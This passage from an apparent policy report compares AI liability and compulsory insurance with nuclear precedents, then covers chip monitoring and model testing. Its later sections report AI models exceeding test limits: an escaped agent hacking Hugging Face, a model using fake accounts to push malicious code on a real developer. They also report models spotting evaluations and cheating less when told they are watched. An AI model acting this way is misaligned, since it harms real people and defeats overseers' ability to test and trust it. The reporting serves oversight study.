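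Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives developers better incentives when the harm could bankrupt them. One example involves a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. The developer can choose among three safety programmes, or do nothing:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Cost of safety plus all expected harm |
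|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme, because it cannot lose more than $5 billion. If courts regard the advanced programme as reasonable care, a negligence rule does better, as it did for the $10 billion plant. The developer then chooses the advanced programme, because spending $50 million on safety costs less than the $60 million it would expect to pay with the basic programme.

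Ramakrishnan says that a negligence rule would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but these figures don't support that. A developer that does nothing expects to lose $100 million, so no liability rule could save it more than that, and the comprehensive programme costs $200 million. If courts accepted only the comprehensive programme as reasonable, the developer would go back to the basic one and risk being held liable.

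Weil's extra damages could close this gap. Suppose the developer should expect 40 linked incidents if it does nothing, and each programme reduces that number by the same proportion as it reduces the probability of the catastrophe. If the extra damages are $100 million per incident, the comprehensive programme becomes the cheapest choice, with a total expected cost of about $400 million compared with $1.1 billion for the advanced programme. But this only works if linked incidents are frequent and the court knows how many to expect.

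### Releasing a system nobody can make safe

Under negligence, the SUV driver in Weil's earlier example would not have to justify making the trip. Weil argues in a 2026 manuscript that this limit of negligence also leaves a serious gap for AI. If no one knows how to predict or prevent some dangerous behaviour, a court can't identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the system can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself by claiming its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent; the developers said they had taken reasonable precautions. Juries might well punish a company that admitted releasing something it couldn't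 control, but the drug precedent is less helpful when a system is useful to almost everyone and carries a tiny risk of catastrophe.

Victims may also struggle to prove carelessness, or to show that more testing would have prevented their injury. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a teenager to commit suicide. The family would not have to find an expert to explain the developer's mistake, though the developer could still try to show that it was careful. Courts have already relaxed the rules on proving causation for victims of asbestos and some drugs, and Ramakrishnan expects them to do the same for AI when the carelessness is clear.

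### Why Ramakrishnan turned to regulation

Either kind of liability can make a developer reluctant to investigate its own systems, much as Dana's wrinkle-cream company preferred not to test its product. Ramakrishnan considers this especially troubling for AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies, and outsiders depend on them to discover the risks. Fear of lawsuits may even influence how a company releases a model. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can keep records of who used it for a cyberattack, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, victims will find it harder to prove which model the attackers used.

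Strict liability can make this worse. If nobody can connect a company with the harm, it owes nothing, however recklessly it acted, and if victims do identify it, it owes the same whether or not its choice was reasonable. Under negligence, a company that chose the riskier kind of release without a good reason is at least harder to defend.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators add damages when a company loses a lawsuit and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or did not hire independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, the company's directors could be personally liable for failing to hire those experts. Weil's larger awards would give companies a reason to hide incidents, and these penalties would work against it. However, they would apply only after somebody had been hurt and had won in court.

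A company that expects to lose nearly everything in a lawsuit may also become more reckless. It has little more to lose, so it may rush out a profitable but dangerous system in the hope of surviving. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection". Large awards for near misses could have the same effect. A developer with $3 billion that expected to pay $2 billion for the clinical trial would have only $1 billion left to lose on its next release.

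In September 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 they were emerging, and Ramakrishnan concluded that liability could no longer be the main safeguard. The law should require developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and give independent inspectors, from government or private firms, the power to check compliance before anyone is harmed.

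## Compulsory insurance: nuclear power and the proposals for AI

The United States uses both inspectors and liability for nuclear power. Government inspectors work at every operating plant year-round, and the plant's owner must carry insurance that covers harm to the public. Several writers want to require insurance for AI, as Bill Joy suggested for nanotechnology, partly because they expect insurers to do some of the inspecting.

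### Three layers of cover

In the 1950s electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the industry can owe the public for an accident and makes reactor owners arrange in advance to pay up to the cap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, describes how the act works in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, as does the Congressional Research Service in *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

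The owner first buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, sells all of it, at an average of about $1.5 million a year per site. If an accident does more than $500 million of harm, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, wherever the accident happened, up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if that isn't enough. With 95 reactors contributing, the insurance and the owners' payments together provide up to about $16.3 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to pay more and where to find the money.

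Victims could wait years for the pooled money, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor and collecting the full amount would take over six years. They would have an easier time in court, though. After a severe release of radiation, the owner gives up most legal defences and is liable for all the public's damages, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident.

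Congress last renewed the Act in 2024. It now expires on December 31, 2065, but a reactor that is covered by then will stay covered for as long as it operates.

### Inspectors who live nearby

The NRC has kept its own inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978, and each plant now has at least two. According to the NRC, they visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch repairs and tests of important equipment, and ask employees about safety concerns. This inspection of use is far closer than the inspection of explosives firms, which an inspector may visit once every three years.

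Inspectors who spend years at a plant may grow friendly with the people who run it, so the NRC moves them after at most seven years and discourages them from socializing with plant staff. Forrest wanted similar rotation for inspectors of molecular assemblers.

In March 2026 the NRC adopted changes that it estimates will cut its routine inspection hours by 38% (NRC, 2026). Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* argues that plants have become safer since 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of staff time and found very little. Inspectors will do more of the work remotely, though the resident inspectors will stay. A good safety record might mean that plants need less inspection, but it could also be a result of inspection. Before the decision, an NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed.

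### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, private insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC. No American accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance, so the pool and the cap remain untested.

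Japan's law makes a reactor's operator liable without limit and regardless of fault, but it requires the operator of a large reactor to have insurance or other financial security for only 120 billion yen, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026). In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant.

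TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had received 188.9 billion yen under an indemnity contract with the state and more than 11.5 trillion yen in grants from a state-backed body. The total is nearly 100 times the required security. TEPCO asks for another grant whenever its compensation payments are about to exceed what it has received, so this money has covered practically all of those payments. The government also bought a trillion yen of new shares and took effective control of the company, as RTTNews' *Fukushima Plant Operator Comes Under Govt. Control* reported.

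The government expects repayment, but AP (2022) reported that repayment was behind schedule and might take more than 40 years in all. Under unlimited liability, TEPCO owed the entire bill but could not pay it. Japan's parliament also accepted some responsibility in the *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (2011), which set up the body that makes the grants and bases the state's duty to help on its past promotion of nuclear power.

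The American system would also have fallen short. Damage to the public from Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. If three American reactors failed at one site, the cap would be $47.8 billion, because owners would pay into the pool once for each reactor. Congress would have to decide how to handle damage above the cap.

### Whether the cap weakens care

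Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters answer that it guarantees victims money that ordinary lawsuits might provide more slowly or not at all. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that the government has made a modest profit on the scheme. The profit is weak evidence against a subsidy, since the government hasn't yet had a disaster to pay for.

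The cap's value to the industry depends on the probability of a disaster. If an accident at one reactor caused $90 billion of harm, the cap would relieve the industry of about $74 billion of that. If the chance of such an accident is one in 100,000 a year, the relief is worth about $740,000 per reactor each year, somewhat less than the $1.1 million annual private insurance premium for a single-reactor site. If the chance is one in 10,000 a year, the relief is worth about $7.4 million.

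The pool may do more than the cap to weaken an owner's reasons for care. Take an owner with one reactor and $10 billion in assets. Without the Act, the $90 billion accident would cost it all $10 billion, well below the cap. Under the Act, its insurer pays the first $500 million and the owner contributes about $166 million, the same as the owner of a well-run reactor elsewhere. A safety measure that removed a one in 100,000 annual chance of the accident would save the owner an expected $100,000 a year in liability without the Act, but only about $1,700 with it. The owner would still have good reason to be careful, because an accident would cost it a valuable reactor, and the NRC could order the safety measure anyway.

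On the other hand, the insurance pool gives every owner a financial stake in how the others behave. If one reactor had an accident, the owners of the other 94 would owe about $15.6 billion in total. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and scores them, usually in private.

The subsidy is explicit for the smallest reactors. A reactor below 100 megawatts does not take part in the pool and needs at most $74 million of private insurance. The federal government pays any further damages up to a total of $560 million.

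### When an insurer bothers to inspect

American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants it covers, and it adds a surcharge for plants they rate poorly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when other insurers would do the same and whether AI could be such a case. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance company that could gain from a law requiring such insurance, although it didn't fund the paper.

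Insurance can make people careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. Besides charging higher prices and offering only partial cover, as Shavell described, insurers can counteract it by requiring particular precautions or refusing to pay customers who broke the policy's terms. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Car insurers have also developed crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. The insurers of Michigan's fuel tanks and the companies that issued bonds to Texas oil drillers seem to have had a similar influence.

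Insurers often have little reason to inspect their customers or help make them safer. Inspecting thousands of small customers costs too much, so insurers wait for claims and adjust their prices. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Competition can also discourage inspection, since an insurer that pays to make a factory safer may lose the factory's business to a cheaper rival the next year. And when harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, premiums rise too late to change behaviour.

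Mutuals, insurers owned by their customers, have the best record of preventing losses because the customers keep the savings. Trout expects the worst results from public compensation funds such as the American oil spill fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel, so a careless oil company pays the same rate as a careful one.

An insurer may also find it cheaper to prevent lawsuits than accidents. Trout cites research by Schwarcz and Wolff, who found that cyber insurers help clients by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information. This works less well under strict liability, because victims don't have to prove carelessness. Under a negligence rule, an insurer with a monopoly might oppose better safety methods. Courts tend to judge carelessness by what is normal in the industry, so raising that norm could make the insurer's other customers liable.

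Insurers have a mixed record of estimating the risk of rare disasters. A 1981 study calculated from nuclear premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, fifty times the rate in an official American estimate. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate, which Trout counts as a success. But the insurers' rate now looks too high. It would have produced about ten meltdowns among the roughly one hundred reactors that American companies have run in the more than forty years since Three Mile Island, and there have been none.

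Insurers made the opposite mistake with terrorism, which they usually covered in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge before September 11, 2001. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they have noticed it, but fail badly with dangers nobody has thought of.

### What AI insurance covers in 2026

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) divides AI risks into those that insurance policies cover explicitly, those they may cover without mentioning AI, and those they exclude. According to Trout, very few policies mentioned AI in late 2025. Insurance brokers generally expected existing business policies to pay for most AI harms seen so far, such as a chatbot's false statements or copyright violations. Courts usually interpret unclear wording in the policyholder's favour.

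Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies to avoid unexpected claims. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Trout expects some insurers to exclude AI from their ordinary policies and sell AI cover separately.

Catastrophes are largely uninsured. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer will pay for any single claim. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* sets out six tests of whether a risk is insurable, including whether the loss is accidental, can be estimated and has a maximum. Losses from a runaway AI system would have no maximum and could not be estimated. Losses from a terrorist's use of AI would not be accidental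 if the terrorist were the one seeking insurance.

### Trout's mandate for the largest developers

Trout compares two ways of making AI companies buy insurance. In the version Trout rejects, a wide range of developers and business users would each need about $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm, most of them small. Insurers would compete on price, do little to study the risk and wait for claims. The largest companies would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, so they would still bear their own losses.

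Trout's preferred law would apply only to the few developers of the most advanced models, and only to specific catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The policy could not exclude infrastructure failures or harms from biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The insurer could not be a captive (an insurer owned by the companies it insures) and would need a high rating for financial strength. With so much at stake on so few customers, an insurer would have to work out how claims might arise before any were made.

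Few insurers would want to sell such a policy. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of that amount. He doubts the market would provide much more than $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120–200 million a year. Trout suggests that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, as reactor owners did to insure their own plants. If they didn't, the government could make insurers form a pool and charge the developers more.

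A mutual insurer for AI would have perhaps five member companies. If one caused $2 billion of harm and they shared the cost equally, each would pay $400 million, so they would have a strong reason to inspect one another. But they are fierce rivals and might not let a competitor's engineers examine an unreleased model. They would also share an interest in keeping premiums low, though Trout hopes the insurer's need for a high financial rating would limit this.

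Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell which AI companies are safer, because insurers have struggled to do this for cyber risks. Trout concedes that it will be hard. But even premiums based on something as crude as the size of a company's operations could discourage it from expanding recklessly, and an insurer can require a particular safeguard without knowing exactly how much it reduces risk.

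Private inspectors might also give governments an excuse not to develop their own expertise, a worry Trout calls well warranted. In an earlier paper on the nuclear precedent, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout says that insurance can't fully replace regulation.

### The state as insurer

No private policy could cover a $1 trillion catastrophe. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, written before Trout took the job at the insurance company, proposed that the government cover such harms and charge developers in advance. Any developer whose model used more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run. If a run had a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a $1 trillion catastrophe, the fee would be $100 million. The government couldn't compensate anybody for human extinction, so the fee for that risk would be only a tax on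 taking it. Trout prefers the fee to Weil's extra damages for near misses because developers would know the price before they acted.

Trout would estimate the odds by surveying experts, including the developers' own, using a method called Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. Experts earn a bonus if their answer proves more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40% choose "one in 10,000" when the average prediction was 20%, those who chose it earn a bonus. Someone who sincerely holds a view has some reason to think that others hold it too, so honest answers should earn the most as long as most of the other experts are honest.

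Developers would also want to play down the danger to lower their fees. Trout therefore suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, and having independent experts greatly outnumber developers. The answers still can't be checked against real catastrophes, so the method may reward experts who all make the same mistake.

Even if the odds were right, the fee might not reward safety. Reactor owners used to pay the government a fee proportional to the plant's maximum power. Trout points out that this could have influenced only how large a plant they built. But the paper recommends basing the AI fee on "effective compute", the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in efficiency. If the fee depended on nothing else, it would give developers a reason to train smaller models but not safer ones. To reward care, the experts would have to know which companies had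 good safeguards, and they could hardly know that without inspections.

Trout would use some of the fees for safety research, through a system called quadratic financing. The government tops up private contributions according to this formula:

*total funding for a project = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²*

If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. Research that helps several rivals therefore gets the most public money, although a company could cheat by posing as several contributors.

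Weil has suggested requiring more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. A model that could help someone make a deadly virus would then need more cover than a larger model that couldn't. Basing the requirement on capabilities would track the danger more closely than basing it on computing power, but someone would have to test the models. If a company's premium rose with each dangerous capability it found, it would have a reason not to look for them.

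*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes copying Price-Anderson more directly, with private companies covering the first layers of losses from an AI catastrophe and the government covering the rest. In return, the government could demand better security, more openness or a share of the premiums. It would have much more leverage to demand these before a disaster, when developers still want its backing, than afterwards, when victims need money at once.

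### Who could pay

Compulsory insurance should matter most for companies that couldn't pay for the harm themselves. In mid-2025 Trout considered which AI companies could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that any company can insure. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion with revenue of around $2 billion a year, probably couldn't unless investors rescued it. OpenAI's position was uncertain for the same reason.

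That estimate for Anthropic is already far out of date. In November 2026 the company sold about $81 billion of shares to the public and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A $20 billion bill would be just over 1% of that value.

Share value isn't cash, and the shares would probably fall after an AI disaster, just when the company needed to sell more of them. But the largest developers can probably now pay for any accident that a private insurer would cover, so the judgment-proof problem is no longer a good reason to make them buy $2 billion of insurance. Trout had already considered other reasons for requiring insurance more important. Overconfident founders may neglect rare disasters, and companies racing for customers may spend too little on safety research that would also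 help their rivals. Still, none of the developers could pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe.

Compulsory insurance would be hard to apply to small users of open-weight models. Suppose a firm with $50,000 in assets adapts a downloaded model and has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $5, because it can lose no more than it owns. Full insurance at a fair price would cost $1 million a year, twenty times the firm's assets, so it would have to give up the work or break the law. Officials can hardly overlook an uninsured nuclear reactor, but to find this firm they would need to know what it was running on its own computers.

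Trout would make the original developer solely liable for uninsurable harms, much as reactor owners are for nuclear accidents. Victims could then sue a company with money. But the developer of an open-weight model can't see what most users do with it or take it back after release, so the insurer would have to do nearly all its inspecting beforehand.

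## AI: inspecting models, companies and data centres

An insurer or regulator can inspect an AI developer's computers, its models or the way the company is run before anything goes wrong. Computers are the easiest to see from outside, but counting them reveals little about what the models can do. Testing a model gives more direct evidence of danger, but both testing and inspecting the company's internal practices normally require the developer's cooperation.

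### Counting chips from above

The largest training runs need specialised chips in numbers that are hard to hide. By 2025 the biggest AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips each, cost billions of dollars and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. Inspectors can therefore monitor chips much as nuclear inspectors monitor enriched uranium.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, showed how much outsiders can learn about a data centre without entering it. They studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, for the research group Epoch AI. Chips turn their power into heat, so Cottier and Bye measured the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate the power supply, which came to about 286 megawatts for four buildings. They ruled out another zone because similar buildings there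 had few cooling towers. Water vapour and moving fans suggested that some of the buildings were running. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

The Horinger data centre had an estimated 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick. That is roughly 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. The estimate is precise enough to rank the two sites but far too rough to show whether somebody has moved a few thousand chips elsewhere.

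Companies' disclosures also help. OpenAI has published the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes the method, which combines the power each type of chip draws with the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year.

The owner of a chip may not be its user. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, in 2026 China has remote access to about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres, and this will rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is 12 times the Horinger estimate. Inspectors who visited every data centre in China would find none of this computing, though its foreign owners should know who is paying them.

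### Checking what the chips are doing

Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI, and companies can use the same chips to train a model and to answer customers' questions. A building full of these chips is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing by itself, and inspectors need records to find out how the chips are used.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed a way to inspect large AI training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a trace of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of every large training run, detailed enough to show how it had produced the model. Inspectors would choose some chips at random, read the saved traces and ask the developer to account for each one. They would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a large undeclared stock.

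Random checks can work well at a declared site. The chance of finding an undeclared run is:

*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips used for the run)ⁿ*

where *n* is the number of chips the inspectors check. If a developer with 100,000 chips used 10,000 of them for an undeclared run, checking 50 chips would detect it more than 99% of the time. If the run used only 1,000 chips, 50 checks would detect it about 40% of the time, and inspectors would need about 300 checks to reach 95%. The arithmetic assumes that the owner can't alter the traces, and it doesn't apply to a site that the inspectors don't know about.

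Even a perfect record would show only how a developer trained a model, so someone also has to test the model to find out whether it is dangerous.

### Testing the models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tests models before and after release, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says companies use the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

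Some tests measure what a model can do, such as break into a simulated computer network. Others assess whether it would misbehave if it had the chance, which AISI calls a significantly harder scientific problem. Testers can see whether a model gets into the network, but a model that behaves well in their tests may behave badly in a situation nobody thought to try.

AISI's inspections include tests for sabotage. Anthropic gave the institute early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 before release. In one test, the model works on safety research, including tasks that would change how future models behave, and the testers check whether it undermines the work unprompted. In another, they start the model partway through an attempt at sabotage to see whether it continues. AISI found no unprompted sabotage in these models or in two others it tested.

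How much access and time outside evaluators get depends on what the developer offers. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before its release in 2025. That is long enough to run a prepared set of tests but leaves little time to investigate unexpected results.

Testing can also do harm. In a 2026 test of hacking ability, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the model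 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, and it then resumed most of its work. Unlike an explosives inspector, who can count dynamite without lighting any, someone measuring how well a model can attack a network has to let it attack something. AI inspectors therefore need safety rules of their own.

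### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a model reveals little about how a company trains its models, who can overrule its safety staff or whether it keeps its promises. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 writes in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis but can require METR to remove certain sensitive details.

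Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its supervisor. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

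There are serious objections to relying on METR alone. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which removes one conflict of interest. But the company still chooses its evaluators, as Gujarat's polluters used to choose their auditors, and an evaluator who hopes for continued access has a reason to soften its criticism. The evaluator's freedom to publish makes the arrangement more useful than a private audit, because outsiders can at least notice if the reports stop.

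OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised in September.

Evaluators can help even before they find anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in each run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, which was seven months old. Anthropic then searched roughly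 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The case resembles that of the Californian workplaces that became safer after a random inspection, perhaps because nobody there had noticed the hazards before.

Without such evaluators, outsiders depend on what a company decides to report. OpenAI has volunteered some awkward information. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026), published in September, covers further cases of worrying behaviour that the company disclosed. But a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to volunteer less.

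### The dismissals at OpenAI

Inspectors learn a lot from employees. After escaping in July 2026, OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the company's own investigation.

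OpenAI says that the three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

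The researchers give a different account. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, says the company told him in conversation, but never in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and never removed it, although she had asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

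In a joint letter published on October 8, the three denied leaking concerns to the press about the monitoring of a new model, as well as any wrongdoing in their contacts with METR. They feared that the dismissals would frighten their former colleagues into silence and give OpenAI an excuse to restrict outside auditors. The November agreements ease the fear about auditors somewhat, since METR is among the assessors, but they don't settle how much METR will be able to see.

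OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Somebody may have broken a rule, and the dismissals may also have discouraged others from speaking. Employees who work with outside inspectors handle confidential material all day, and if it is unclear what counts as cooperation and what counts as misconduct, their safest course is to tell the inspectors less. Written terms on what staff may share would help, as would independent review of dismissals.

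### Undisclosed models and trade secrets

Developers use models internally before they sell them, so a test timed to the release comes too late to prevent anything that goes wrong before then. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, with no customer involved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses its coverage of unreleased models and has a section on the review before internal use. But evaluators who check such a report start from the company's own list of models. Counting chips can't show whether the list is complete, because the same data centre could train one large model or several smaller ones.

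Trade secrecy is a more respectable reason for withholding information. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as details of its training and computing, would help competitors. Embedded evaluators are a sensible compromise, since they can read the secrets and publish only their conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluators, and each cut the company requires before publication makes that harder. American negotiators raised a similar objection to inspections of biological laboratories in 2001, but unlike Anthropic, which has let inspectors in, they refused all visits.

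### Models that suspect a test

Inspection has a further problem when a model can recognise that it is being inspected. In December 2026 AISI reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

The 96% figure comes from a single test of one model, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how often the model wonders the same thing during ordinary work. If it did so 90% of the time, its suspicions would hardly help it tell a test from a real task, whereas at 5% it would be good at spotting tests. Either way, the figure doesn't show that the suspicion changed what the model did.

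Evidence on that point conflicts. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models for OpenAI and found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance. Telling it what the evaluation was for substantially improved its performance if the description was right and substantially worsened it if the description was wrong. All six models also performed worse in tests than in comparable real use, whereas Volkswagen's cars performed better in tests than on the road.

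A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some evidence to the contrary. The researcher gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the previous version's only from 57% to 53%. An inspector who saw only the 7% would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that results for older models may not hold for newer ones.

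Developers could measure more systematically how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal signs linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says almost nothing about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Experts disagree even about models they have studied closely. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic differ on whether models newer than Mythos 5 behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being tested.

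Models from more than one developer have shown suspicion that they are being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes research that found this in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Bad behaviour during a test still counts against a model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the AISI incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A passed test is weaker evidence than a failed one, because a model that behaves well might be safe or might have guessed that it was being tested.

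Inspectors can also monitor models in use, usually by having another AI review an agent's actions and written reasoning. This is less artificial than a test. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Downloaded models and cheaper training

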